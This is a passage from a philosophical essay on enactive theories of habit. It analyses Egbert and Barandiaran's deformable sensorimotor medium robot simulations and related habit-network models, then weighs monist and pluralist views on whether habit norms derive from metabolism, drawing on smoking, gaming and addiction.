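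The field equation has no term that marks a reach to A as wrong. A peak forms there just as it would at B, and the word "error" comes from the experimenters. Barandiaran and Rama accept this explanation and agree with Esther Thelen and Linda Smith that the same processes produce correct reaches and errors. Norms are therefore not needed to predict where an infant will reach.

In the experiment with the discs, the two discs in each pair were identical, so an infant who went back to A ignored the cue but still got a disc to handle, if that was all she wanted. In Piaget's version, an infant who searches at A ends up without the toy. The model explains both reaches in the same way, and both strengthen the memory of A. If only the second is a failure for the infant, the difference should show in what she does next. After finding A empty, she should search elsewhere, adjust or become frustrated,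 but with a disc in her hand she should have no reason to.

Researchers could test this by letting infants carry on after a wrong search, instead of starting a new trial. If the infants regularly went on to search at B, that would be good evidence that their behaviour was organised around getting the toy. But a field theorist could add a rule that finding A empty weakens its pull. The extended model might then also predict the search at B, still without any term for failure. To show that missing the toy was bad by the infant's own standard, a pluralist would have to show that something in her network of habits depended on finding it.

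## Simulated habits in a deformable sensorimotor medium

It is hard to find out what an infant's habits depend on, but in a simulation researchers can inspect or remove any part of a habit. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) designed a robot controller for this purpose, the iterant deformable sensorimotor medium (IDSM), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*.

They compare it to a field where walkers wear trails in the grass. In the IDSM, the field is sensorimotor space, in which each point is one combination of sensor readings and motor settings, and a path is what the robot senses and does over time. Each path the robot takes makes similar paths more likely later. In the robots of Aguilera and colleagues, by contrast, acting on a preference did not by itself strengthen it.

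The IDSM has no reward signal and no predefined list of stimuli and responses. The absence of reward would be familiar to neuroscientists. In *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, Collingwood (2025) writes that experimenters define habits as stimulus-response relationships that form when an action regularly occurs in the same context, whatever its outcome. But the IDSM has no separate stimuli and responses to connect, so any units of behaviour have to emerge from a continuous flow of sensing and moving.

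### How the medium works

As the robot moves, the controller records "nodes". Each node has a position **p**, which is the robot's sensorimotor state at that moment, and a velocity **v**, which is how that state was changing. It also has a weight w, which starts at 0 and helps determine how much influence the node has. The controller rescales every sensor and motor value to between 0 and 1, so the sensorimotor space of a robot with one sensor and one motor is a square with sides of length 1.

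How much a node counts depends partly on its distance r from the robot's current state:

d = 2/(1 + exp(1000r²))

This is 1 at the node itself, about 0.15 at a distance of 0.05, and less than 0.0001 at a distance of 0.1. It also depends on an influence factor that rises with the node's weight:

ω = 2/(1 + exp(−0.0025w))

A new node has an influence factor of 1. The factor can approach 2 if the weight keeps rising, and it approaches 0 if the weight keeps falling.

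The sum of ωd over all nodes is the density φ, a measure of how familiar the current state is. The controller adds a node only when φ is below 1, so it records the robot's behaviour in places that are new or where the old nodes have faded. A new node has no effect on the motors for 10 time units. Without this delay, the newest nodes would always be the closest, and the robot would copy what it had just done instead of its older behaviour.

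Each active node affects the motors in two ways. The velocity term pushes them to change as they did when the controller recorded the node, and the attraction term pulls the state towards the node's position. The controller removes the part of this pull that lies along **v**, so that it does not speed up or slow down the recorded movement. Suppose that a robot with two motors and no sensors has a single node at (0.5, 0.5) with velocity (0, 0.1), and that its state is (0.47, 0.52). The node lies 0.03 to the right of the state and 0.02 below it. The controller discards the vertical part of the pull because the recorded movement was vertical. The motors therefore change at the rate (0.03, 0.1), and the robot repeats the old movement while drifting back to the old path.

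With many nodes, the controller takes a weighted average:

d**m**/dt = (1/φ) Σ ωd(**v** + **a**)

Here **m** is the motor state and **a** is the attraction. The controller uses only the motor parts of **v** and **a**, because it cannot set the sensors directly. What the robot senses next depends on its body and surroundings, so a habit can form only where these support it.

The weights change according to the rule

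dw/dt = −1 + 10d

so a node loses one unit of weight per time unit and gains up to ten while the robot's state is nearby. It makes a net gain only when d is above 0.1, which means that the state must be within about 0.054 of it. If the robot visited the node's exact position and otherwise stayed far away, it would have to spend more than a tenth of its time there to keep the weight from falling. The influence factor of an unvisited node falls from 1 to about 0.15 after 1,000 time units.

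Few behaviours keep the robot in one state for a tenth of the time. If the robot goes round a loop of length L at constant speed, the average value of d for a node on the loop is about 0.068/L, so nodes keep their weight only if the loop is shorter than about 0.68. In one of Egbert and Barandiaran's demonstrations, two motor settings trace a circle about 2.36 long. A node on that circle would lose about 0.7 units of weight per time unit even if the robot never stopped circling. The habit can still last because its nodes are replaced, much as a cell's molecules are. Once the density falls below 1, the controller adds a new node that records what the robot is doing there.

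### Whether neglect can end a habit

Egbert and Barandiaran write that if the robot cannot enact its habits, all the nodes degrade and all patterns eventually disappear. They compare this to the regular currents in a heated liquid, which disappear when the heating stops. The nodes do degrade, but the behaviour need not change, because the controller divides by the density.

Suppose that all the nodes near a state record a motor change of 0.1. When they are new, the average is 0.1. After 1,000 time units without a visit, each node counts for 0.15 as much, but the density has also fallen to 0.15 of what it was, so the average is (0.15 × 0.1)/0.15, which is still 0.1. A robot that returned to this state would make the same motor change as before. It would also add new nodes as it moved, so enacting the habit once could restore much of it.

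Fading matters when some nodes fade more than others. If another behaviour has meanwhile laid down an equal number of fresh nodes in the same place with a motor change of −0.1, the average becomes

(0.15 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1)/1.15 ≈ −0.074

and the robot follows the newer behaviour. Nearby habits can intrude too. A fresh node at a distance of 0.054 has about 9 per cent of the say against a fresh node on the spot, but about 40 per cent against one that has faded for 1,000 time units. In this model, then, a habit is lost mainly by being outweighed. The image of the trail is misleading here, since an abandoned path grows over even if nobody makes another.

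This weakens the claim that these habits are precarious in Di Paolo and Thompson's sense. Without enactment the weights fall, but the disposition to behave can remain intact as long as nothing competes with it. Egbert and Barandiaran could reply that a habit is more than its nodes, since they count the repeated behaviour as part of the habit, and that behaviour has stopped if the robot cannot perform it. But by that standard, a person's habitual way of walking would also cease to exist whenever they sat down.

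A better reply is that a habit in a moving robot always has competitors, because everything the robot does leaves nodes. The rest of the robot's behaviour therefore endangers a neglected habit. This fits the view that norms belong to networks of habits. It also means that the limits of a habit's viability depend on what else the robot does, so they cannot be found by studying the habit alone. Whether human habits fade with disuse or give way to competitors is a question for psychology.

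In *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2022) replaced the original weight function with a threshold. A node has full influence while its weight is above zero and none once it reaches zero. Where few active nodes are nearby, the motors change at random. A node that starts with weight w₀ and loses k units per time unit disappears after w₀/k time units without a visit. A habit is lost once all its nodes have disappeared, whether or not another habit competes with it.

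This makes the habits precarious in the full sense, but it does so by changing one function in the program. A simulation of this kind can therefore show what would follow if real habits were precarious, but it provides no evidence that they are.

### Training a robot and handing over control

In the simplest 2014 experiment, the robot moves along a line past a light at position 0. Its motor sets its velocity, and its one sensor reads 1/(1 + x²) at position x. The robot starts at −2.5, and for 20 time units a separate training program drives it back and forth between about −3.5 and −1.5, so its sensor reading varies between about 0.08 and 0.31. The IDSM records nodes during this time but does not control the motor.

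When the IDSM took over, the robot kept oscillating with about the same amplitude and rhythm, and at the same distance from the light. At time 35, Egbert and Barandiaran moved it back to its starting position, which put it in an unfamiliar sensorimotor state. It soon returned to the trained oscillation.

The recovery shows that the medium can reproduce a behaviour and correct deviations from it, but it does not show that the behaviour maintains itself, because the nodes had had hardly any time to fade. At time 35, even a node the robot had not visited since the start would have kept about 96 per cent of its influence.

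This robot could not learn some behaviours. For example, a trainer might make it oscillate with one amplitude for ten seconds and then with another at the same frequency. The nodes could not capture this change because its timing would depend on elapsed time, not on anything the robot sensed or did. Egbert and Barandiaran suggest that adding a variable to track time would solve the problem.

The next robot has two wheels, two light sensors that point in different directions, and a square arena with a light in the middle. One of three training programs controlled it for 100 time units. In the first, each wheel slows down as the sensor on the same side receives more light, so the robot turns towards the light and stops near it. The second adds a rhythmic wiggle. The third connects each sensor to the opposite wheel, so the robot turns away from the light. Every 50 time units, Egbert and Barandiaran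 moved the robot to a random position and gave its motors random settings.

After training, the first two robots continued to approach the light, and the third continued to avoid it. They also kept the style of movement they were trained in. The robot that had learned to wiggle, for example, still wiggled. Each eventually settled into long-term behaviour that showed no sign of changing. Egbert and Barandiaran call this the first clear case of a habit in their model, because the behaviour lasted longer than its nodes would have remained effective without reinforcement.

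That reasoning leaves out the division by density. Nodes that had faded together would have kept producing much the same behaviour, so the behaviour's survival does not prove that reinforcement was necessary. A better test would be to delete the term 10d from the weight rule and run the robot again. If the robot kept its trained behaviour, recording new nodes would be enough to maintain it. If the robot still kept the behaviour when the controller also could not record new nodes, the medium would be acting as a store of instructions, like the vinyl record that fails Barandiaran's definition of habit.

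### Habits from random beginnings

A trainer chose the behaviours in these experiments, so the results do not show whether habits can form by themselves. To test this, Egbert and Barandiaran gave a robot of the same design 5,000 random nodes, generated from 100 random walks through its four-dimensional sensorimotor space. Each step changed every sensor and motor value by at most 0.05. The random nodes stand in for whatever gives an animal its first movements, such as reflexes or help from a parent.

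In each trial, they placed the robot at a random position, gave its motors random settings and let the IDSM control it for 100 time units. They then sorted its paths over the last 25 time units into five groups by eye. In one group, the robot circled the light in a square with rounded corners. In all five, it stayed within a fixed range of distances from the light. Other robots, with different random nodes, had habits that kept them away from the light, or had habits of both kinds.

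Some of the patterns did not last. One robot (not the one whose paths were sorted) repeated a tight loop that brought it slightly closer to the light each time. Eventually, it reached a part of sensorimotor space where different nodes governed its movement, and its behavior changed. A habit can thus create the conditions that end it, without any outside disturbance.

Existing habits also limit which new ones can form. A robot that always turns away from the light never experiences strong light, so it cannot acquire habits that involve strong light. Egbert and Barandiaran compare this to an ecosystem in which some habits compete and others help one another to persist. They also distinguish two senses of "adaptive", since a habit may be good at surviving changes in its surroundings but bad for the organism that has it.

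The experiment shows that organised behaviour can arise without a designer choosing its form, but it is weaker evidence that the patterns sustain themselves. An unvisited node keeps about 88 per cent of its influence over a trial of 100 time units, so fading can have done little to remove competitors in that time. Many systems that follow fixed rules also settle into repetitive motion. To distinguish a self-sustaining habit from an ordinary cycle, one would have to compare the robot with a copy whose nodes could no longer change, as Aguilera and colleagues did when they froze their robot's connections. Sorting paths by eye can also mislead, because two paths can look alike on the arena floor while the robot senses and moves quite differently.

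### How the body shapes the habits

The 2022 version avoids this last problem by looking for repetition in sensorimotor space. Egbert and Barandiaran plotted which nodes the robot's state came close to over time and looked for sets of nodes that it kept revisiting, though they still picked out the sets by hand.

In these simulations, a source of both light and sound circles the arena and slows to a stop once per lap. "Visual" robots have two sensors that respond more strongly when they are close to the source and facing it. "Auditory" robots have two sensors that respond to how fast they approach or move away from the source, much as an approaching siren sounds higher. The robots are otherwise identical. None of them is trained, because random movement in unfamiliar states gives them behaviour to repeat.

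Egbert and Barandiaran ran ten robots of each kind and chose one of each for close study because these two had a wide variety of habits and returned to some after a break. Some of the other robots soon settled into one pattern for the rest of the simulation. Egbert and Barandiaran labelled seven patterns in the visual robot. In one, the robot pursued the light, and in another it avoided the light and moved in squarish loops. A third pattern appeared at about time 250 and not again until about time 1,250, when the robot enacted it a few times. Its nodes then survived until near the end. So a habit in this model can lie dormant for a long time, but only while its nodes still have some weight.

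The visual and auditory robots each had a habit of circling the source at a roughly constant distance. The patterns of sensing and moving that produced the circling were clearly different, though an observer might call it one behaviour. In a larger comparison, with 50 robots of each kind, the distributions of motor settings were more alike among robots with the same sense than between robots with different senses (p = 0.011). Egbert and Barandiaran (2022) conclude that sensorimotor contingencies constrain which habits can form, although nothing in the controller describes those contingencies.

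This bears on the earlier complaint that a theory of contingencies leaves out norms. In these robots, the contingencies help determine which patterns can keep going, so they affect the habits' viability conditions. But the difference in motor settings does not itself show that the habits sustain themselves, because changing the sensors would probably change the movements of any robot whose sensors affect its motors.

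Zarco and Egbert (2019), in *Different Forms of Random Motor Activity Scaffold the Formation of Different Habits*, varied the robot's early movements instead of its senses. Their robot operated in a one-dimensional world and moved at random whenever it encountered new conditions. Depending on the settings for this random movement, it tended to acquire habits of staying still, moving steadily in one direction or oscillating. Zarco and Egbert suggest that evolution could adjust such settings so that animals tend to form habits that help them survive. If so, a habit could have its own conditions for persisting, while the body's needs influenced which habits an animal was likely to have.

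Egbert and Lola Cañamero had already connected the IDSM with bodily needs in 2014, when they investigated how a biological system and a system of habits could share essential variables. These are quantities, such as blood sugar, that an organism must keep within limits to stay alive. The work was part of a project, concerned partly with diabetes, that asked how unhealthy habits form and how people might turn them into healthy ones. These questions cannot arise in the basic IDSM, because the weight of a node depends only on how often the robot comes near it. A habit that ruined the robot's health would gain strength like any other until the robot could no longer perform it.

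### Does a simulated habit regulate itself?

In 2018, Egbert applied the three conditions for agency (individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity) to patterns in the IDSM. He argued that some of them are autonomous individuals, and that they can adapt to changes in their surroundings in ways that improve their chances of lasting. He then compared this with two ways bacteria might swim towards food. In one, the bacterium responds to an external chemical regardless of the state of its metabolism. In the other, that state affects how it swims.

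The simulated cell of Barandiaran and Egbert swam in the first way, and so followed its norm blindly. The original IDSM has a similar limitation. The attraction term draws the robot back towards familiar states, which helps preserve its habits. But the pull is no stronger when a habit is in danger, and if all the nodes in an area weaken together, the robot's behaviour does not change.

The threshold version responds slightly more to its own condition. When the active nodes nearby run out, the robot moves at random and may find an old habit or start a new one. However, this response begins only after the local nodes have gone, and it does not favour movements that would rescue the habit. It falls short of the requirement in *The Challenge of Normativity* that a system steer its behaviour by distinguishing better from worse at the time.

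The robots also do poorly on Barandiaran and Rama's requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The oscillating robot adjusts its movements when someone displaces it, which is a simple form of modulated execution. But nothing counts as finishing, since the robot oscillates for as long as the simulation runs. When the looping robot drifted into a new pattern, the old one ended because the robot had moved, not because it had achieved or abandoned anything.

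### Habits that depend on one another

In 2020, Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese criticised the IDSM and related models as too minimal to explain intelligent behaviour, and called for artificial agents that could develop increasingly complex networks of habits. Felix Woolford and Egbert took a step in this direction the same year with a controller that stores sequences of sensorimotor states. It compares the robot's recent behaviour with these sequences and re-enacts one that fits, so the robot can respond differently to the same momentary state depending on what led up to it. They tested it on a task loosely inspired by colour perception, in which the robot had to respond differently to different objects. The robot's behavioural history came from an evolutionary process.

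Woolford and Egbert (2022), in *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, then linked several habit-forming units together. Only one unit controls the robot at a time, and it hands over to another when the robot reaches a certain range of sensorimotor states. Each unit has its own record of past movements. The active unit usually copies the stored movement that best matches the robot's present state and direction of change, instead of averaging over many nodes. Each unit holds a limited number of nodes and loses old ones only to make room for new ones, so here too the robot forgets old behaviour by replacing it.

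The main innovation is how the controller strengthens behaviour. Suppose unit 1 hands over to unit 2. If unit 2 then reaches one of its usual exits in time, the controller marks what the robot did under unit 1 as worth repeating. If it doesn't, the controller marks the recent behaviour of both units as something to avoid. An action therefore succeeds or fails by its effect on the next action. This is a simple version of the dependence between schemes that Di Paolo and colleagues describe, in which losing one scheme can disrupt others.

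Woolford and Egbert tested the network on a task that Randall Beer introduced in 1996. Circles and diamonds fall towards a robot that can move left and right, and it has to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. The robot has seven sensors, each of which detects objects along a ray, and a network of five units. It receives no score, but the height at which an object reappears depends on whether it hit the robot. A circle reappears 100 units above the robot if it hits and 300 units above if it misses. A diamond reappears 300 units above if it hits and 100 if it misses.

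After a wrong response, the robot therefore has to wait at least 12.5 seconds for an object to fall a further 200 distance units at 12 to 16 per second. But a controller unit has only 8 seconds to reach its usual exit before the controller starts searching for another to activate. The delay breaks the normal sequence, and the controller discourages whatever led to it.

| | First 20 objects of each shape | Last 20 objects of each shape |
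|---|---|---|
| Circles caught | 37% | 97% |
| Diamonds avoided | 76% | 99% |

These are averages over 64 runs, each with at least 2,000 circles and 2,000 diamonds. The robots did better with diamonds at first because a robot is more likely to miss an object by chance than to hit it. Most of them learned to sweep their sensors across the object before moving under it or away from it, as Beer's robots had done after artificial evolution. When Woolford and Egbert swapped the behaviour of the two shapes, the robots learned to catch diamonds and avoid circles, though they took longer to respond correctly to the diamonds. In 16 other runs with diamonds alone, the robots often just moved at full speed in one direction.

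The swap shows that what the robots learned depended on how each shape affected the sequence of their own actions, not on a built-in preference for circles. But Woolford and Egbert acknowledge that they designed the five units, the links between them and the conditions for moving from one to another so that keeping the sequence going would solve the task. They grant that in this experiment the mechanism plays a role like that of an external scoring rule. They argue, however, that the robot would still develop some stable behaviour in surroundings they had not arranged for a task.

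The fixed network also prevents the robot from ever coming to treat the long wait as normal, however often a diamond hits it. In Piaget's terms, the robot can change its behaviour to compensate for a disturbance it has met, but it cannot ignore the disturbance or anticipate new ones. The movements within each unit can improve or deteriorate, but the network whose continuation supposedly sets the standard cannot be lost, because the links between units remain in the program even when the robot's behaviour breaks down. Woolford and Egbert say the next step is a network that forms and maintains its own links.

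Habits can also depend on other agents. In *Towards modelling social habits*, Bedia, Heras-Escribano and colleagues (2019) used a different kind of controller, whose internal stability evolved together with success at approaching a light. When several such robots acted together and the researchers made them blind to the light, they continued their behaviour as long as they could still perceive one another. Robots whose internal stability had evolved without any connection to their success did not continue. The result suggests that other agents' behaviour can help sustain a habit, though here too evolution selected the behaviour by a score the researchers chose.

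### What a simulation can establish

Egbert calls his method "philosophy of mind using a screwdriver", a phrase from the computer scientist Inman Harvey. A working model can refute a claim that something is impossible. The threshold version of the IDSM would be a counterexample to the claim that behaviour cannot sustain the mechanisms that produce it without chemistry, reward or an inner model of the world. Its nodes last only if the robot revisits them, and the robot revisits them because they influence how it moves.

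Egbert and Barandiaran also deny that the nodes represent anything. The robot cannot access them without acting on them, and no other part of the controller uses them. If that is right, we can state the conditions under which a habit persists without mentioning anyone's intentions or beliefs, which avoids the circularity that worried Rowlands. Woolford (2023), in *Sensorimotor Intelligence and Habits in Simulated Artificial Agents*, similarly concludes that habit-based models can produce adaptive behaviour guided by maintaining internal structures, and presents this as groundwork for behaviour that is meaningful to the agent.

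The 2022 paper goes further, claiming that a habit that must be enacted to survive gives the robot, in a basic sense, a problem of its own, whereas a self-driving car that takes someone to dinner solves the passenger's problem. The simulation supports the claim that the habit will disappear unless the robot enacts it. It cannot support the claim that this is a problem for the robot, because the program contains only positions, velocities, weights and rules for changing them, and a longer run or a larger network would add more of the same. A reader who already accepts that heat is bad for a cell may see the loss of a habit the same way, but nothing in the output would persuade someone who doubts that what would end a thing is therefore bad for it.

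Egbert treats the larger question as open. In 2026 he joined a three-year international research programme on how agency and meaning arise in living systems and whether artificial systems could have them. In the University of Auckland's *Could AI develop goals of its own?* (2026), he describes an agent as "a system for which events and things matter" and says that even the simplest bacteria act on their own behalf in a way that current AI does not.

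Simulations could still make the proposed norms more exact. Barandiaran and Egbert calculated a normative field for their cell, and one could calculate a similar field for a habit in the IDSM. One could run the program from many combinations of robot position, motor settings and node weights, and record whether the habit lasted and, if not, how small a change would have saved it. This would map which movements help the habit continue, and by how much. A pluralist could propose the map as a precise standard, but it would look the same whether or not the end of the habit mattered to anything.

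## Whether sensorimotor norms derive from metabolic norms

Monists about autonomy say that the end of a simulated habit doesn't seem to matter to anything because nothing in the simulation is alive. They can accept most of what pluralists say about how habits form, persist and depend on one another, but they hold that the standards habits seem to set derive from the survival of the body.

### The case for a single source

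Monists start from Hans Jonas's claim that an organism has needs because it must constantly replace its own matter. In *The Enactive Approach to Habits*, Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019) trace the idea that survival is "the mother-value of all values" to Jonas. According to Barrett, *The Embodied Mind* had tied norms only to limits that a system must not cross. Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela later drew on Jonas to go further, interpreting an organism's self-maintenance as self-affirmation. If norms require a being that affirms its own existence, a habit is an unlikely source of them.

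Habits also produce less than cells do. A cell makes the membrane and catalysts it consists of. Years of walking influence which of a man's neural connections are strong and how thick his tendons are, but his metabolism makes the proteins and fats in them and supplies the energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Habits also depend on metabolism more than it depends on them. A man who spends months in bed may lose his habitual stride while his metabolism continues, but he would lose all his habits if his metabolism stopped.

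Monists can add that nobody loses anything when a pattern merely stops recurring. A tune is not harmed when people stop humming it. Someone who gives up sugar in tea may miss it for a while, but the one who misses it is the person, a living organism, and not the habit.

Monism can also explain why a habit seems to have a standard. Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, call a process functional if it contributes to a system's self-maintenance, and normative if other processes rely on it in making their own contributions. The lungs ought to take in oxygen, for example, because the rest of the body relies on it. A monist can extend this to the walker, whose body relies on his legs to fetch food and keep him out of traffic. A faltering stride does this less well. On this view, his stride on his first morning in stiff shoes was defective even though he came to no harm, just as a leaking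 heart valve is defective even on a day spent in an armchair.

Most of the philosophers whose work supports this case have held a weaker view. Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker come closest to the full position. Barandiaran regards their 2000 work as typical monism because they subordinate every higher level of organisation to biological autonomy. But Jonas wrote in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that a feeling animal strives to preserve itself as a feeling being, not just as a metabolising one, which allows for ends that began as means to survival. Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) roots mind in life but also treats the nervous system as autonomous.

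Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio's *Biological Autonomy* (2015) explains living organisation as a closure of constraints. A constraint channels a process while staying largely unchanged itself, as a blood vessel channels the flow of blood, and a set of constraints is closed when they depend on one another for their upkeep. But Moreno also co-wrote the account of nervous systems that pluralists rely on. In *What is Agency?*, Virenque and Mossio (2023) count the transition from agency to cognition among the challenges that autonomy theory still faces, and Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) treat organisational theory and enactivism as different ways of explaining purpose in nature.

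Goncalves argues in a 2025 dissertation that enactivism grounded in biological autonomy is more robust than sensorimotor enactivism. This argument counts mainly against theories of sensorimotor contingencies that have no concept of autonomy, and less against a theory that attributes autonomy to habits. On the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 242 Kathryn Nave*), the philosopher Kathryn Nave defends closure of constraints as a foundation to build on and discusses the brain as metabolic. If neural activity is itself part of metabolism, a monist can question whether behaviour ever became independent enough of it to set its own norms.

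### How nervous systems became partly independent

Barandiaran and Moreno start their account of this independence with bacteria. *E. coli* senses sugar and steers through chemical reactions that are largely separate from those that build and repair the cell, so it can vary its behaviour without disrupting its metabolism. But both sets of reactions take place in the same small space, so they would interfere with each other if steering became much more complex. Chemicals also diffuse too slowly to coordinate the movements of a large body.

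Neurons, which appeared about 600 million years ago, removed these limits by sending fast electrical signals along particular branches. Barandiaran and Moreno call the result hierarchical decoupling. It is hierarchical because metabolism builds the nervous system and supplies its energy. It is a decoupling because the signals interfere little with the neurons' upkeep, and because the body's metabolism does not determine most of what the nervous system does. Knowing what other neurons are doing and how the animal is moving through its surroundings would help us predict some neurons' activity much more than knowing the condition of the liver.

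The signals also work through their pattern, not their energy. Pulses make a muscle contract, but the muscle's own metabolism powers the contraction. Plants have no comparable system. To explain how a plant interacts with its surroundings, we have to consider how fast its cells multiply and how much water it has, whereas we can explain much of what an animal does by how it senses and moves.

The body's needs still reach the nervous system, but as signals. Barandiaran and Moreno describe hunger, pain and pleasure as "strong perturbations" of neural activity. Hunger may send the walker to a café, but it doesn't determine how he places his feet on the way or explain why he always chooses the same café. A pluralist can therefore say that hunger, like a steep hill, disturbs a network of habits that has its own organisation, but does not set the network's norms.

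But Barandiaran and Moreno also give hunger a role that a hill does not have. They write that body signals regulate behaviour according to the organism's needs, and shape neural activity towards goals that mostly originate in metabolism. Despite the local decoupling, they say, there is a global coupling, so adaptive behaviour must ultimately satisfy metabolic demands. They also say that biological needs, which lie outside sensorimotor activity, set the viability limits of adaptive behaviour. These claims strongly support the monist view. Barandiaran and Moreno think norms of another kind become possible only when the nervous system has taken over more of the organisation of behaviour, and they leave that stage to other work.

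The decoupling thus shows that metabolism leaves much of behaviour undetermined, but something other than a norm might determine the rest. For example, small neural circuits called central pattern generators produce robust rhythms through interactions among their neurons, but stability alone does not make a rhythm, or any other attractor, a norm.

Barandiaran and Rama offer a better reply to the objection that habits do not produce what they depend on, by applying closure of constraints to behaviour. A cell doesn't make its atoms or energy either, but it makes constraints that channel them. Sensorimotor activity does the same by influencing how neural circuits develop, which synapses strengthen, how muscles work together and how people arrange the objects around them. If autonomy depends on producing constraints, a network of habits could be autonomous without making proteins.

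Monists can answer that metabolism helps to produce the same constraints, since a synapse needs protein as well as repeated use. Di Paolo and Thompson's procedure for finding closed networks doesn't determine where one network ends and the other begins. An animal's metabolism and its habits of eating and drinking depend on each other, so together they form a closed network. If the habits also sustain one another, they form a smaller closed network within it. Monists and pluralists disagree about whether the smaller network has norms of its own or only serves the larger one.

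### Three kinds of independence

Pluralists often defend three claims together that need different evidence.

| Independence of | The question | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Could something without a metabolism have sensorimotor norms? | A system that has such norms but no metabolism |
| Content | Can a sensorimotor norm require something that the body's survival does not? | An act that is good for a habit but useless or harmful to the body |
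| Priority | Can a sensorimotor norm prevail over a metabolic one? | A conflict between the two in which the sensorimotor norm wins |

Norms can depend on something for their existence without taking their content from its needs, and they can prevail over those needs. A printed newspaper, for example, cannot exist without paper, but what makes an article accurate has nothing to do with what keeps the paper mill in business. The editors could even campaign to close the mill, though the newspaper might close as a result. We also could not find out whether newspapers need paper, or only some medium, by studying only printed ones.

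The weakest evidence that sensorimotor norms have content independent of metabolic norms comes from habits that make no difference to health. Di Paolo wrote in 2005 that habits "work within the boundaries of metabolic viability but are underdetermined by it". For example, an animal may have several equally good ways of getting food and still keep to one. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* quotes the explanation in *Sensorimotor Life* that people prefer some ways of acting because those ways are "habitual and comfortable".

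Monists can easily accommodate this. Countries differ over which side of the road to drive on, but they all have a rule for the same reason, to prevent collisions. Similarly, an animal might need some dependable way of feeding to survive, while its history determines which one it has. Monists would find it harder to explain in this way why people keep up habits that damage their health.

### Habits that harm the body

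A smoker who lights a cigarette after every meal strengthens the habit and injures their lungs. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese think such habits pose a difficulty for the enactive account. If a habit's norm is its own continuation, enacting it is always good by that norm, which seems to leave no room for bad habits. They therefore define a bad habit as one that helps to maintain itself but harms the person's well-being by consistently overruling other actions and habits that are relevant to the situation.

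Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese imagine Alice, a professional cellist who also climbs mountains. Climbing sometimes injures her hand or clashes with a rehearsal, so it can be bad for her playing, but that doesn't make it a bad habit. It would become one if she regularly climbed at the expense of more appropriate activities. Online gaming likewise becomes a bad habit when it crowds out housework, homework and friends. Their definition of a bad habit doesn't mention bodily harm, although harm may follow, and they cite a player who died of exhaustion after two days of continuous play.

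In addiction, one habit comes to dominate the whole network. Schütz, Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2018), in *The Clinical Concept of Opioid Addiction Since 1877*, use this idea to explain why patients who intend to stop taking drugs still smuggle them into treatment. They suggest the patients are trying to preserve a way of life that the treatment threatens. Such behaviour can be inventive, as when a smoker lights a cigarette undetected on a long flight, so it is more than a fixed response to a stimulus. But the addict sees fewer possibilities in familiar places, so a nightclub that was once somewhere to dance and meet people becomes a place to buy drugs.

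The definition works less well for someone whose other habits have already gone. If a man no longer has friends, hobbies or a job, his drinking has little left to overrule, so by this definition it seems to become less bad as it does more damage. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese could reply that other actions are still relevant to his situation. But then they need a standard of relevance, and their examples of homework and housework suggest that it is partly social. They could also point to the frustration they think addicts feel at being unable to develop other sides of themselves, but a contented drinker would not feel it.

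Smoking is a poor test of whether habits have norms apart from the body's, because the body adapts to nicotine. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese credit Di Paolo with suggesting that relying on a way of life can alter metabolism until metabolism depends on the habit. A smoker in withdrawal then has a bodily need of a sort, and a monist can describe the conflict as one between the body's present and later needs. Gaming is a better test because the player takes no drug, though a monist could still say that games exploit a reward system that evolved to serve survival.

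Monists can also reply, more generally, that a system can regulate itself badly. Barandiaran and Moreno imagine an organism that holds its temperature at 42°C although this harms it. 42°C doesn't become the right temperature just because the organism keeps returning to it. Monists can say the same of a gamer who goes back to the screen after every interruption. A conflict between habit and health therefore doesn't prove that there are two norms, and pluralists still need their argument that a self-sustaining network of habits sets norms at all.

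If that argument works, however, it is hard to deny that the norms differ in content, because in conflict cases the same act can be good by one and bad by the other. A monist might object that even a derived norm can conflict with its source, as when a safety rule proves dangerous in an unusual situation. But safety rules usually promote safety, whereas smoking does not help the body survive.

Cases like those of the smoker and the gamer cannot show independence of existence, meaning that habits would have norms even in something without a metabolism. Both people are alive, and there is a conflict only because their bodies have needs.

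The gamer's habit, rather than exhaustion, determined what the gamer did, but it doesn't follow that the habit's norm had more authority than the metabolic norm. Neither monists nor pluralists have a neutral scale for ranking the two. The habit also prevailed only briefly, because it ended when the gamer died.

It seems that a habit can be bad for itself. Suppose that someone smokes 20 cigarettes a day and dies ten years early as a result. Each cigarette made the next more likely, but together they prevented 20 × 365 × 10 = 73,000 later ones. If the norm is to keep the habit going for as long as possible, the smoker would have followed it better by smoking less. Barandiaran and Rama's comparison of a lone habit to a parasite also fits here, since a parasite that kills its host too quickly may die with it. So the body's survival is one of the habit's own viability conditions. But that doesn't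 make metabolism the source of the habit's norm, because by the habit's standard the body matters only as a means to more smoking, as the supply of tobacco does.

Sensorimotor and metabolic norms could also come to agree without one deriving from the other. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese describe a simulation in which Egbert and Cañamero gave an IDSM robot a blood-sugar level that it could sense. In several trials, only habits that kept blood sugar within healthy limits lasted. The level was part of the robot's sensorimotor state, so a habit that let blood sugar drift kept changing the conditions for its own repetition. Smoking may persist despite being unhealthy because most of the damage comes after decades of repetition, but Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese say that the emergence of unhealthy habits needs further modelling.

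Success in treating addiction doesn't favour either side. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese cite a follow-up study in which 67 per cent of participants who had taken psilocybin alongside cognitive behavioural therapy were not smoking a year later. They suggest that the drug disrupts established patterns of brain activity and so allows habits to reorganise. But a monist could also explain the result, since a drug that acts on the brain might correct a faulty bodily craving.

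### The agent's point of view and the standard

Mojica proposes a view that combines elements of both positions. If living individuals act primarily to maintain themselves, it is unclear how norms that are not their own could guide them, or how they could acquire habits that do not affect their existence as individuals. Mojica therefore separates the agent's point of view from the criteria for judging an interaction. The point of view is that of an individual in the enactivist sense. The criteria come from a self-maintaining system that the interaction belongs to, which may or may not be that individual.

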